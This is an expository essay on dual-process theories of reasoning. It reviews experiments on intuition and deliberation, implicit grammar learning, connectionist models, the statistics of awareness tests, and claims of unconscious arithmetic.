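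Other evidence fits the older picture better. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016) tracked how people moved a computer mouse towards their answers to problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle. People who ended up choosing the correct answer first moved towards the tempting one, while those who chose the tempting answer showed no attraction to the correct one. Frederick had noticed something similar in his participants' crossed-out answers. These findings and those of the two-response experiments can both be true, because some people may have the right answer at once while others have to overcome the wrong one. Two-response experiments are better for estimating the size of each group, because they separate the groups, while an average mouse path combines them.

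Correct first answers may come from earlier deliberation. Boissin and colleagues gave some participants a short explanation of problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle between two rounds of testing. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) reports that most correct answers appeared at the first opportunity, and that the explanation made correct first answers more common. This resembles Smolensky's account of practice, in which knowledge that begins as a rule later produces behaviour directly. But the improvement came much faster than he expected, so the explanation probably reminded people of arithmetic they already knew well.

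Checking may also be useful when it doesn't change the answer. In *System 2 and cognitive transparency*, Beauvais and colleagues (2025) concluded that deliberation helps people justify sound intuitions. A person might be confident in "5 cents" at once but only be able to explain why after working through the sum. The awareness claim would then be true of this person and the control claim false, because inspection let them report the grounds for the answer but didn't change it.

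### What prompts a check

A theory with an optional checking stage has to explain what starts the checking. De Neys calls this the switch problem. If people had to deliberate to find out whether an answer needed deliberation, the theory would still have to explain what started that first deliberation. The trigger therefore has to come from Type 1 processing or from something between the two types.

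One candidate is the feeling of rightness that Thompson and colleagues measured. The conference abstract *Instinct vs Reason* describes an intuition as an answer together with a judgement of how right it feels. How quickly an answer comes to mind seems to affect this feeling. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), faster first answers felt more right, and people then spent less time reconsidering them. When the problems were hard to read, people spent longer on them but didn't change their answers more often. Time spent thinking is therefore a poor measure of whether inspection has had any effect.

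The feeling of rightness is a kind of inspection without symbols, like the betting by the networks in Cleeremans's work. It can mislead people, because a wrong answer may come to mind faster than the right one if it is more familiar.

Another candidate is conflict between intuitions. Researchers compare problems in which the tempting answer is wrong with similar ones in which it is right, for example by changing Jo's study to 995 doctors and five nurses. People tend to be slower and less confident on the problems with a conflict, even when they give the wrong answer. This suggests that some people who choose "doctor" in the original problem have noticed that the numbers make "nurse" more likely.

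In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues used scalp electrodes to look for signs of this conflict in brain activity. Base-rate problems with a conflict produced larger responses in the first few hundred milliseconds after the decisive information appeared. That is probably too early for a person to have worked through a calculation. But the brain could produce such a response after registering that two cues disagree, even if the person didn't know how to combine them.

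De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, turned these ideas into a more general theory. Intuitions have different strengths, and the mind monitors how uncertain the competition between them is. Deliberation starts when uncertainty exceeds a threshold and continues until it falls below it. A simple formula shows how this could work. Let each intuition have a strength between 0 and 1, and let uncertainty be

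1 − (strongest intuition − next strongest).

Suppose one person gives "10 cents" a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2, so their uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For a second person the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second person stops to think. If working through the sum changes their strengths to 0.1 for "10 cents" and 0.9 for "5 cents", their uncertainty falls to 0.2 and they answer.

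This solves the switch problem, since comparing strengths takes no deliberation, but it also makes conscious inspection depend on which answers unconscious processing produces. A person who has no strong alternative to "10 cents" won't check it, even if they can do the sum. The control claim would then be true mainly of people who already have some doubt.

Some critics think this is too narrow. The title of a commentary by Cho and colleagues describes deliberative control as "more than just reactive". People sometimes plan to be careful, for example because an examiner has warned them about trick questions or a lot of money is at stake. De Neys's theory could allow for this by lowering the threshold in such situations, but it would then also need to explain how people set the threshold. Other critics propose that a person collects evidence for each answer until one has enough support. More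 careful thinking could then be the same process with a stricter standard, without a separate kind of processing.

### Logical intuition or surface matching

Researchers have often called correct intuitions "logical intuitions", although hybrid theories don't require them to come from logic. If the term were literally accurate, unconscious processes would be applying something like rules of inference, which would contradict the claim that unconscious processing is subsymbolic. Two studies published in 2025 suggest a simpler explanation for some of the evidence.

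Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, used invalid arguments that many people accept, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would also prove that humans are flowers. A person with an intuitive grasp of logic should sense a conflict between the believable conclusion and the invalid reasoning. If the argument is about humans instead of roses, the person should sense no conflict, because the conclusion is unbelievable too.

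In the first experiment, with data from 94 students, the average confidence ratings out of 100 were as follows:

| | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid arguments** | 76 | 69 |
| **Invalid arguments** | 66 | 72 |

People were less confident about valid arguments when belief and logic conflicted, as theories of conflict detection predict, but more confident about invalid arguments when the two conflicted. Kosourikhina and Handley think people intuitively took the invalid arguments to be valid. The roses argument would then have raised no conflict, while the argument about humans would have, because it seemed to prove something absurd.

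They tested this with arguments containing nonsense words, so that belief couldn't help, and a seven-second limit. Participants accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment with 151 students, the figures were 63% and 62%. People who accepted more of the nonsense arguments also accepted more of the invalid arguments in the main task. Seven seconds may be enough for some deliberation, and participants took almost four on average. But if they did deliberate, it didn't help them tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

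Kosourikhina and Handley suspect that people use a matching heuristic, a rule of thumb that favours conclusions whose parts match the premises. A connectionist network could do this easily, because it only has to respond to similarity. Alternatively, people may accept the conclusion because it is probable given the premises, or may read "if a pet meows, it's a cat" as also meaning that all cats meow. None of these requires applying correct logical rules. People still seem to notice conflict between their intuitions, so the result counts against logical intuition more than it counts against De Neys's general theory. It also means researchers can't assume they know where a participant will feel a conflict.

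Ghasemi and colleagues tested the matching explanation by teaching people logic. They used arguments with four forms:

| Form | Conclusion matches the premises? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| If P then Q. P. So Q. | Yes | Yes |
| If P then Q. P. So not Q. | No | No |
| If P then Q. Q. So P. | Yes | No |
| If P then Q. Q. So not P. | No | No |

On some trials participants judged whether the conclusion followed, and on others they ignored the argument and judged whether the conclusion was believable. Earlier researchers had found that valid arguments made conclusions seem more believable, and took this as a sign of intuitive logic. The last two argument forms separate logic from matching, because both are invalid but only one matches.

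Before training, matching strongly affected judgements of both validity and believability. In the second experiment, which had 130 participants, people judging validity accepted the matching invalid arguments more often than the others by an estimated 93 percentage points. They then studied the four forms and took a test, which they could repeat up to twice if they scored below 90%. After this training, the difference fell to 21 points. Training didn't reliably reduce the effect of matching on judgements of believability. In an earlier experiment with 202 students and weaker training, the effect fell by 31 points for validity and by nine for believability, though the fall for believability was uncertain.

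If logic had caused the effect on believability, people who had just learned that the third form was invalid should have stopped favouring it. This holds even if participants had no reason to use the lesson when judging believability, because the effect was supposed to be evidence of automatic logic, which operates whether or not people want to use it. The experiment doesn't rule out logical intuition, because in its second version validity affected believability somewhat more than matching alone did.

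Ghasemi and colleagues also asked whether one underlying quantity, such as the felt strength of an argument, could explain both kinds of judgement. If it could, a change that increased acceptance on one question should never decrease it on the other. The data did not fit this pattern, so at least two quantities affected the answers. A single reasoning process, rather than two systems, could still produce this result by giving different weights to belief, matching and logic depending on the question. The researchers mention a single-process model with more than one parameter as a candidate.

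Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*. In their first experiment, 45 participants were told to estimate probabilities from either a stereotype alone, such as "strong" for a boxer, or the number of people in each group alone. Their scores, which were higher when estimates were closer to what the instruction called for, averaged 83 when the two sources agreed and 61 when they conflicted. Conflict lowered scores by about the same amount under both instructions, so people couldn't entirely ignore the numbers even when told to. The effect was smaller but still clear when the groups were less unequal, such as 700 and 300.

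This shows that people take in the numbers without trying to use them, but it doesn't show that they understand probability. As Ghasemi and colleagues point out, picking the larger group is enough to get the "correct" answer. Suppose that a boxer is three times as likely as an IT engineer to match the description "strong". If there are 995 engineers and five boxers, the odds that a strong person is an engineer are

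995 : (5 × 3) = 995 : 15, or about 66 to 1.

With 700 engineers and 300 boxers, the odds of engineer to boxer are 700 to 900, so the person is probably a boxer. Anyone who favours the larger group in the second problem is using the numbers without reasoning correctly about them. Participants also had no deadline and took six to eight seconds on average to enter an estimate, so some of the influence may have come from deliberation.

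### One network for quick and careful choices

Another test of the division is whether one model can explain both quick and careful thinking. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026), Forst and Glöckner had people make 60 choices between two stocks. Each time, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well or badly, and participants saw how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 people to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and 61 to decide consciously and take their time. Everyone rated their confidence after each choice.

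In one task, the predictions were as follows:

| Expert | Right in the past | Stock A | Stock B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | Good | Good | Neither |
| 2 | 79% | Bad | Good | B |
| 3 | 73% | Good | Bad | A |
| 4 | 63% | Good | Bad | A |

The take-the-best rule goes through the experts from the most to the least reliable and stops at the first whose predictions for the two stocks differ. Here that is Expert 2, so the rule picks B. A person who counts favourable predictions picks A, by three to two.

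The researchers judged choices against naive Bayes, which combines all the evidence, assuming that the experts make mistakes independently and that both stocks are equally promising beforehand. An expert who is right 79% of the time gives odds of 0.79/0.21 ≈ 3.76 in favour of B. The other two give odds of 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.70 and 0.63/0.37 ≈ 1.70 in favour of A, which multiply to about 4.60. The overall odds are 4.60/3.76 ≈ 1.22 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 55%.

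Forst and Glöckner compared such rules with a parallel constraint satisfaction model, a network that searches for the most coherent interpretation of the evidence. It has one unit for each expert and one for each stock. Another unit, the driver, keeps the expert units active and has stronger connections to more reliable experts. An excitatory connection between an expert and a stock represents a favorable prediction, and an inhibitory connection represents an unfavorable one.

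A simplified version shows how it settles. Suppose the driver's input, *w*, pushes an expert's activation, *a*, towards a maximum of 1, while the unit loses 5% of its activation at each step. Activation stops changing when the gain, *w*(1 − *a*), equals the loss, 0.05*a*, so

*a* = *w* / (*w* + 0.05).

Let each expert's input be *w* = (success rate − 0.5)^*P*. The 0.5 is subtracted because an expert who is right half the time is useless. *P* determines how much extra weight the best experts get, and one version that Forst and Glöckner tested set it to 1.9 for everyone. Expert 2 then has an input of 0.29^1.9 ≈ 0.095 and settles at about 0.66. Experts 3 and 4 settle at about 0.55 and 0.29, which add up to 0.84. Expert 1 supports both stocks equally, so A leads by 0.84 to 0.66.

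In the full network, the stocks also influence the experts. As A becomes more active than B, it strengthens the units for Experts 3 and 4 and weakens the one for Expert 2. The network settles into a stable state in which one stock and the evidence for it are dominant, and this takes longer when the evidence is closely balanced. A different value of *P* can reverse the choice. If *P* is 3 in the simplified version, Expert 2 settles at 0.33 and the other two at 0.20 and 0.04, so the network chooses B, as take-the-best would.

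| | Told to decide intuitively | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices that agreed with naive Bayes | 87% | 91% |
| Choices that agreed with the network, fitted to each person | 91% | 95% |
| People whom a version of the network fitted best, when tested on new choices | 74% | 66% |

People instructed to deliberate took longer, chose slightly better and described their thinking as more conscious, but the instructions did not significantly change which model fitted people best. In the main analysis, which combined choices, times and confidence, the network fitted 59% of participants best. A rule that adds up the predictions weighted by reliability fitted another 28% best, and a simpler rule fitted 13%. The network predicted response times and confidence better in the deliberating group, whereas it should have fitted that group less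 well if deliberation meant switching to step-by-step rules.

The network's main advantage was in predicting response times. People were slower when the stocks were closely matched, as the network predicts, whereas a rule that adds up all the predictions takes the same number of steps in every task because there are always eight. But a person who added up the predictions and then rechecked close results would also be slower on close choices, and none of the rules compared included rechecking. The weighted rule predicted individuals' confidence slightly better than the network did and matched their choices nearly as often.

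Forst and Glöckner leave open whether the same process underlies all intuition and deliberation, since other models might fit as well and other tasks might require effortful steps. People in the intuitive group took more than five seconds per choice, long enough for some deliberation, so the two groups may have thought more alike than their instructions suggest. The network's success also doesn't support the subsymbolic half of the format claim, because each of its units stands for a whole concept, such as "Expert 2". Smolensky distinguished networks of this kind from his own.

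### Do speed, effort and awareness go together?

Critics of dual-process theories argue that the features these theories assign to each of two systems don't reliably occur together. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul (2009) doubted that the features are perfectly correlated. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer similarly noted that six features with two values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would occur if the features always went together.

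David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) made the same objection in *The Mythical Number Two*. Their paper is evidently the source of the description of dual-process theory as a "convenient and seductive myth" that Güss and Powell (2026) quote in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*. Everyday skills such as typing illustrate the problem. A practised typist intends to type a word and can stop at any moment, but uses little effort and is unaware of most finger movements. Typing is therefore intentional and controllable, like deliberation, but also fast and largely unconscious, like intuition.

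In the stock experiment, a more direct example, the instruction to deliberate changed people's speed and their feeling of conscious choice, but their descriptions of their own thinking didn't become more rule-based or sequential. Güss and Powell reach a different conclusion by studying the names for the two kinds of thinking. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to compare definitions of terms such as "intuitive", "automatic" and "Type 1", and found them very similar. This shows that psychologists have described intuition in similar words for decades, but it can't show that the features they describe occur together in people's minds.

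Evans and Stanovich doubt that any psychological theory could meet the standard of perfectly correlated features, and they point out that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer name no theorist who assumed it. They concede that a number of supporters, as well as critics, think the features go together, and that attempts to group the theories, including their own, encouraged this view. But to distinguish two types of processing, they need only one property that all cases of one type have and all cases of the other lack, such as dependence on working memory. They also accept that Type 1 processing can be correct and Type 2 processing biased, so correct first answers in two-response experiments don't refute their distinction. But such answers do count against the default-interventionist expectation that people usually have to correct their first answer to get the right one.

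Dual-process theorists also have a possible reply to Forst and Glöckner. Stanovich divides Type 2 processing into a reflective level, which governs how willing someone is to think further, and an algorithmic level, which keeps suppositions separate from beliefs. Forst and Glöckner suggest that their instructions acted on the reflective level and didn't trigger a different kind of process at the algorithmic one. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the distinction between types of process harder to test with the usual instruction to think carefully. De Neys argued in 2021 that no existing evidence could settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and that researchers would learn more by studying how each works.

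The best behavioural evidence for a separate rule-following process comes from experiments that give people an explicit rule. In an eye-tracking study that Forst and Glöckner cite, people told to deliberate looked at the information in much the same way as people told to decide intuitively, but double-checked it more. People told to calculate weighted sums looked at each item for much longer. Ghasemi and colleagues found a similarly specific effect of logic training, as a short lesson greatly changed judgements of validity but barely changed judgements of believability. Both this effect and the benefit of the rule of thumb in the sugar factory are hard to explain with a network that learns only by small adjustments, but not hard to explain with Smolensky's.

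"Thinking carefully" therefore seems to cover different activities. Someone who takes longer to choose stocks may be continuing or repeating the same process, whereas someone who works out that the bat and ball would cost $1.20 is following steps they could write down. The claim that inspection is symbolic is much more plausible for the arithmetic than for the choice of stocks.

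## Experiments on learning and calculating without awareness

In the experiments on first answers and later checking, people consciously read each problem and often already knew a rule that would solve it. To find out whether people can follow rules unconsciously, psychologists have instead shown people material without telling them about a regularity in it, or hidden the material itself.

### Learning a grammar from examples

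Arthur Reber introduced the first method in 1967. He asked people to memorise strings of letters without telling them that an artificial grammar had generated the strings. The table below shows one of his grammars. You make a string by beginning at the start, picking one of the two letters at each position, and moving to the position that letter leads to, until you reach the end.

| Position | One option | Other option |
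|---|---|---|
| **Start** | T, go to 1 | P, go to 2 |
| **1** | S, stay at 1 | X, go to 3 |
| **2** | T, stay at 2 | V, go to 4 |
| **3** | X, go to 2 | S, end |
| **4** | P, go to 3 | V, end |

TXS, PTVV and TSXXTVPS are legal strings. TXV is not, because TX leads to position 3, where only X or S can come next.

After the memorising phase, the experimenter reveals that the strings followed rules and asks people to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. People typically sort about 65% of the strings correctly, when guessing should give 50%, but they can say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously extracted the grammar. If so, unconscious learning can produce something much like symbolic rules, which would count against the format claim.

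Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people learn something much simpler, namely which letters go together. They used a similar grammar with the letters M, R, T, V and X. Some participants studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes. Others studied 51 separate pairs of letters, in roughly the proportions in which the pairs occurred in the strings. The second group couldn't have worked out the grammar, because they never saw the order of the pairs. They still classified 61.0% of the test strings correctly, compared with 59.3% for people who had studied whole strings. (These figures leave out strings with an illegal first letter, which nobody could detect from pairs alone.)

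In a second experiment, participants studied whole strings, and the test included two kinds of illegal string. One kind contained a pair of letters that the grammar never produces. The other, such as VRXRM, contained only legal pairs, but one was in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau subtracted the percentage of legal strings that people rejected from the percentage of illegal strings that they rejected, so guessing would score 0. People scored 19.6 on strings with an illegal pair and only 7.0 on strings with a misplaced one. They had learned a little about position, apparently mostly about how strings begin.

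The last experiment tested whether people were aware of the pairs. After studying the strings, 58 new participants rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave pairs from the strings an average of 4.4 and other pairs 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then calculated how these people would have done on the first experiment's test if they had rejected every string containing a pair they didn't recognise. The calculated score was 18.9, and the people who had taken that test scored 17.2.

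Participants who can't describe the grammar may therefore never have learned it. They could partly recognise what they did learn, but this doesn't show that they used it consciously. In *Principles for Implicit Learning*, Cleeremans (1997) points out that people may be able to express knowledge on a sensitive test without having acquired or used it deliberately.

Scores near 60% also need to be compared with those of untrained people. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reports that untrained people score anywhere from 45% to 60% on such tests, so a trained group can score above 50% without having learned anything. Perruchet and Pacteau's second experiment dealt with this by including people who had studied randomly ordered letters, and they scored about 0.

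Reber had other evidence for abstract knowledge. He and a colleague asked people to solve anagrams of strings from the grammar. The frequency of letter pairs in the solutions correlated with their frequency in all the strings the grammar can produce (0.72), but not with their frequency in the strings people had studied (0.04). Perruchet and Pacteau reply that the anagrams came from strings people hadn't studied, so the available letters made pairs that were rare in the studied strings more likely. Some of those pairs were also doubles such as TT and XX, which are easy to remember.

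Transfer is harder to explain by fragments. People can do better than chance even when the test strings use a new set of letters, so that no studied pair appears. This looks like the independence of role and filler that a language of thought would provide, though some of the transfer could come from patterns of repetition. TXXVV in new letters might be MRRKK, and someone could notice that both strings end in two doubled letters without knowing anything about the grammar's positions.

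### A network that predicts the next letter

Pair knowledge isn't the only alternative to unconscious rules. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a small network on Reber's grammar. They used a simple recurrent network, a design by Jeffrey Elman that handles sequences by feeding part of its own activity back to itself. For each letter it works as follows:

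1. The current letter switches on one input unit.
2. Three "hidden" units, which lie between input and output, compute their activations from that letter and from a copy of their own activations at the previous letter.
3. Output units, one for each letter and one for the end of the string, compute their activations from the hidden units. A high activation is a prediction that this letter comes next.
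4. During training, a learning procedure compares the prediction with the letter that does come next and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The copy in the second step is the network's only memory. Without it, the network would make the same prediction after every X, but the grammar allows different letters after different Xs. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) followed the trained network through the string TXXVV.

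| Just presented | Letters the network predicts |
|---|---|
| Start marker | T or P |
| T | S or X |
| First X | S or X |
| Second X | T or V |

When the second X arrives, the copied activity is the pattern from the first X, so the hidden units produce a different pattern than they did for the first X, and the prediction changes. Each of the two legal letters comes next half the time in training, so the network learns to activate both partially. The researchers counted a letter as predicted if its activation exceeded 0.3.

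After training on 60,000 strings, the network processed 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were legal. It accepted all the legal ones and rejected all the others. It also made correct predictions throughout legal strings more than 100 letters long.

No one gave the network a rule or programmed it to form one. The researchers then looked for the grammar in the hidden units and found that the patterns of activity fell into groups corresponding to the positions in the table above. Patterns within a group differed slightly depending on how the string had reached that position. "Position 3" is therefore a good approximate description of a state of the network, which is the relationship that Smolensky proposed between symbolic descriptions and intuition. With 15 hidden units instead of three, most of the groups no longer matched the grammar's positions, but the network could still sort the strings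 perfectly.

The network performs too well to be a good model of people in Reber's experiment. It was trained on 60,000 strings and made no mistakes, whereas people see about 20 and are wrong a third of the time. The network early in its training is a better comparison. Cleeremans and colleagues report that it first learns which letters can follow each letter anywhere in the grammar, and only later distinguishes an X at one point in the grammar from an X at another. The first stage is much the same as learning the legal pairs of letters, so people who have studied strings for ten minutes may resemble the network at that stage.

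The network did badly on one task that would be easy for a symbolic program. The researchers built a grammar in which the last letter of a string depended on the first, with the same possible sequences in between. A program could store the first letter and use it at the end. Training didn't lead the network to retain the first letter, because that letter didn't help predict any in the middle. Even after 2.4 million letters, the network predicted both endings equally. When the researchers made the likelihood of the middle letters depend slightly on the first letter, it predicted the right ending 66.9% of the time, the wrong one 11.3% of the time, and neither clearly in the remaining cases. Later network designs handle such dependencies much better, so this weakness of one design isn't evidence that intuition needs symbols.

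### Can a stored rule be unconscious?

In *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, Cleeremans restates his more general argument that unconscious knowledge can't be symbolic. In a symbolic system, a stored rule does nothing until a processor retrieves and applies it. A system that can retrieve a rule could also inspect it, report it or use it for something else. Unconscious knowledge is supposed to affect behaviour without being available in this way. The weights of a network fit that description, since nothing has to look them up.

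He illustrates the difference with two thermostats. One is wired to turn on the heating when the temperature falls below a certain point. The other runs a computer program containing the rule "if the temperature is below this point, turn on the heating". They keep the house equally warm, but only the second contains a rule that another part of the program could examine or change.

The inference from retrieval by a processor to awareness in a person is weak. Most software follows rules that it has no way to output, and a brain might likewise contain rule-following systems with no connection to speech or deliberate reasoning. Cleeremans calls this view the "shadow" theory because it adds an unconscious mind that is just like the conscious one except that it lacks consciousness.

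Another reply compares unconscious knowledge to compiled code, a program translated into a form that runs quickly but is hard to read. Cleeremans answers that compiled code always starts as readable code, so if the comparison held, all unconscious knowledge would once have been conscious. Against this, he cites evidence that people pick up spelling regularities that nobody made explicit. This is a good answer to the idea that intuition is always practised reasoning, but a weaker one to the shadow theory, which can allow the unconscious mind to form its own rules. His argument seems to show that networks explain unconscious knowledge with fewer assumptions, but it doesn't rule out unconscious symbols.

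### The trouble with awareness tests

All of this assumes that some of the knowledge is unconscious, which is hard to prove. Reber thought it was enough to show that people know more than they can express. Critics such as Shanks want evidence that people have no conscious knowledge of the relevant facts. Cleeremans accepts that meeting Reber's standard doesn't strictly prove that knowledge is unconscious, but doubts that anyone can meet the stricter standard, because participants remain conscious throughout an experiment.

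Researchers usually try to meet the stricter standard by showing that people do no better than chance on an awareness test. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) examines how good such tests are by reviewing experiments on contextual cuing, in which people search for a T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters recur, and people gradually find the T faster in those. At the end, they are asked which arrangements they have seen before, or where the T would be. If they seem to be guessing, researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious.

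The review covered 181 statistical tests of awareness from 73 studies, and 78.5% of them found no significant awareness. But if no participants had been aware, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant by chance, and 21.5% were. Across the tests with enough information to estimate the effect, participants scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The median sample was 16 participants, which gives a test about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size, almost exactly the proportion of tests that were significant. An 80% chance would require at least 66 participants.

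The average might combine some experiments with full awareness and others with none. To check this, Vadillo and colleagues left out all the significant results, and the rest still showed a small average effect of 0.16. They also simulated people who recognised just two of 12 recurring arrangements and guessed the rest, and this also produced a fairly small effect. Their statistical comparison of the two hypotheses was less one-sided, as most individual results somewhat favoured the absence of awareness but none did so strongly. These experiments are on visual search, so the figures don't transfer directly to Reber's task, but the reasoning applies to any claim that rests on a failure to find awareness.

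Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance. In *Regressive research*, Shanks shows that this fails because scores on a short test depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers tend to be people who were unlucky. In one contextual cuing experiment, 14 of 40 people scored at or below chance on the first half of the awareness test, and these "unaware" people had learned at least as much as everyone else. On the second half, nine of the 14 did better and only two did worse, so they had probably known something all along. *Progressing, not regressing* proposes a statistical correction that keeps false positives at the usual rate, which may make selecting participants a usable method.

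An average score can also hide signs of awareness. Suppose ten people answer 100 two-choice questions about something hidden. Five get 60 right and the other five get 40 right, perhaps because they perceived something but mixed up the two buttons. The average is exactly 50%, so the usual test finds nothing. But if all ten were guessing, scores this far from 50 would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, designed tests of whether every participant was guessing. They applied these and standard tests to 79 published effects from 15 papers on unconscious processing. All the tests agreed about 61 effects. For six others, only the new tests found signs of awareness, and for three, some standard tests found signs that the new ones missed. Better statistics therefore change the conclusion in a minority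 of cases, but a published report that "participants were unaware" can't be accepted without checking.

### Numbers people don't see

Experiments that hide the stimulus itself make it clearer what people are supposed to be unaware of. The best-known method is masking, in which a number or word appears for a few hundredths of a second, with meaningless shapes shown before and after it, so that people report seeing only the shapes.

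Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press a key to say whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5, and showed them a masked number just before it. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reports that people responded faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5 than when they were on opposite sides, regardless of whether the numbers were digits or words.

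One explanation is that people had pressed the same key for "9" so often that its shape triggered the movement without their registering that 9 is a large number. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene ruled this out by using masked numbers that participants never had to respond to when visible. The effect remained, so participants seem to have compared the unseen numbers with 5.

This is a rule-like operation on unseen input. The rule "if the number is larger than 5, prepare the right hand" works for both "7" and "seven", which have no visual features in common. Such abstractness is one of the properties that defenders of a language of thought look for. But a network could also learn to turn both shapes into a similar pattern for quantity, so the result doesn't show whether the representation is symbolic. The participants had consciously understood the instructions and were carrying them out on visible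 numbers, so the experiment shows that an unseen number can enter a procedure that a person has consciously set up.

Masking only works with very brief stimuli. To hide an image for longer, researchers use continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees the still image while the other sees a rapid series of changing patterns, which can dominate what the person sees for a second or more. There is less evidence that numbers affect responses when hidden this way than when masked. *Comparing unconscious processing during continuous flash suppression and meta-contrast masking* reconsiders an earlier report of number priming with flash suppression. The identity of the hidden number made a difference only when it was two away from the visible number in one direction, and not at three other distances. In *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues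 (2023) still describe the findings from flash suppression as strikingly mixed.

Critics of the field have mostly not shown that unconscious priming is unreal. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (2026) reports evidence for it by analysing each person separately instead of averaging over people. Participants practised the tasks thoroughly and came back for repeated sessions, which provided enough data for this analysis. The result makes effects of a single unseen stimulus easier to believe than the more elaborate effects that some researchers have claimed.

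### Subtraction without awareness

The most ambitious of these claims came from Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues (2012), who reported that people can read phrases and do arithmetic without awareness. Over 300 students took part, according to Scientific American's *The Unconscious Brain Can Do Math*. In the arithmetic experiments, flash suppression hid calculations such as 9 − 3 − 4. People then saw a number and had to say it aloud as quickly as they could. They were faster when the number was the answer to the hidden calculation, here 2. The effect occurred with subtraction but not with addition.

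If the finding were sound, it would seriously challenge the subsymbolic–symbolic model. Subtracting two numbers in turn is a textbook case of applying rules to symbols, which the model assigns to conscious inspection. Hassin concluded more generally that unconscious processes can carry out all the basic functions that conscious ones can. *Definitely maybe* questions whether flash suppression is a suitable way to establish this.

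Shanks notes that only three of Sklar's nine experiments included an objective test of awareness, which is one weakness. The statistical analysis was another. Some visible numbers are easier to say than others regardless of the hidden sums, and with a limited set of numbers those differences can look like an effect of the sums. *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously* reanalysed the original data, allowing for differences between the numbers as well as between the people. It found weaker evidence for priming than Sklar and colleagues had reported and concluded that the data did not fully support their claims.

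Researchers can also check whether any priming comes from calculation. If a person's brain has calculated the answer 2, a visible 3 should be easier to say than a visible 8, because numbers prime each other more strongly when they are close together. If 3 is no easier to say than 8, something other than the answer might be responsible for the priming, such as the digits in the sum.

*A direct replication* repeated the experiment with 94 people from a different population. The results were close to the reverse of the original ones, with signs of priming for addition and none for subtraction. Nobody had predicted that the results would differ between countries in this way, and we would expect such a reversal if most of the differences are noise, though a defender of unconscious arithmetic could count the addition result as partial support. The evidence for multi-step arithmetic without awareness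 is currently poor.

### Passing a result to the next step

The failure of this evidence matters because working out 9 − 3 − 4 takes two steps, getting 6 from 9 − 3 and then using the 6. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene (2009) directly tested the ability to use the result of one step in the next. They showed people a digit and asked them to add 2 to it or subtract 2 from it, then compare the result with 5. With the digit 4, the right answer after adding is "larger", because 4 + 2 is 6, although 4 itself is smaller than 5.

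When the digit was visible, people did the addition and the comparison only roughly in sequence. They began the comparison before they had finished the addition, and at first they compared the original digit with 5 instead of the sum. When Sackur and Dehaene hid the digit and asked for guesses, people did better than chance on each operation alone but could not chain the two. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining is slow, effortful and dependent on conscious perception.

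Their explanation draws on global workspace theory. One specialised processor can add and another can compare, and both can work on an unseen digit. But the comparing processor needs the sum, and the adding processor can pass it on only by broadcasting it, which makes it conscious. On this view, the output of one operation can become the input of another only if it is conscious.

A failure to chain could also have a duller cause. If the only difficulty is in perceiving the digit, two operations should be about as accurate as one. But if each operation adds errors of its own, the chain will be worse. Suppose each step goes right 60% of the time and each mistake reverses the final answer. The answer is then right when both steps succeed or both fail:

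(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52.

An experimenter would need nearly 4,000 trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing 52% accuracy from guessing. A smaller experiment might therefore miss unconscious chaining that occurs but is very unreliable. Even if it exists, such chaining wouldn't support the idea that unconscious thought reasons as well as conscious thought, because a process that is right 52% of the time is of little use for a calculation with several steps.

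Later researchers have reported more than single operations. François Ric and Dominique Muller (2012), in *Unconscious Addition*, found that people recognised a number faster if it was the sum of two preceding digits and a hidden instruction had told them to add. The effect seemed to persist when the digits were hidden too. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) describes studies where people seem to combine the meanings of two unseen numbers. These results extend the list of things people can do with unseen input, but they don't clearly involve chaining. Most adults know 2 + 3 = 5 by heart, so the two digits could activate the answer in one step, as "bread" brings "butter" to mind. A better test would require an intermediate result that people can't have memorised as part of a familiar fact.

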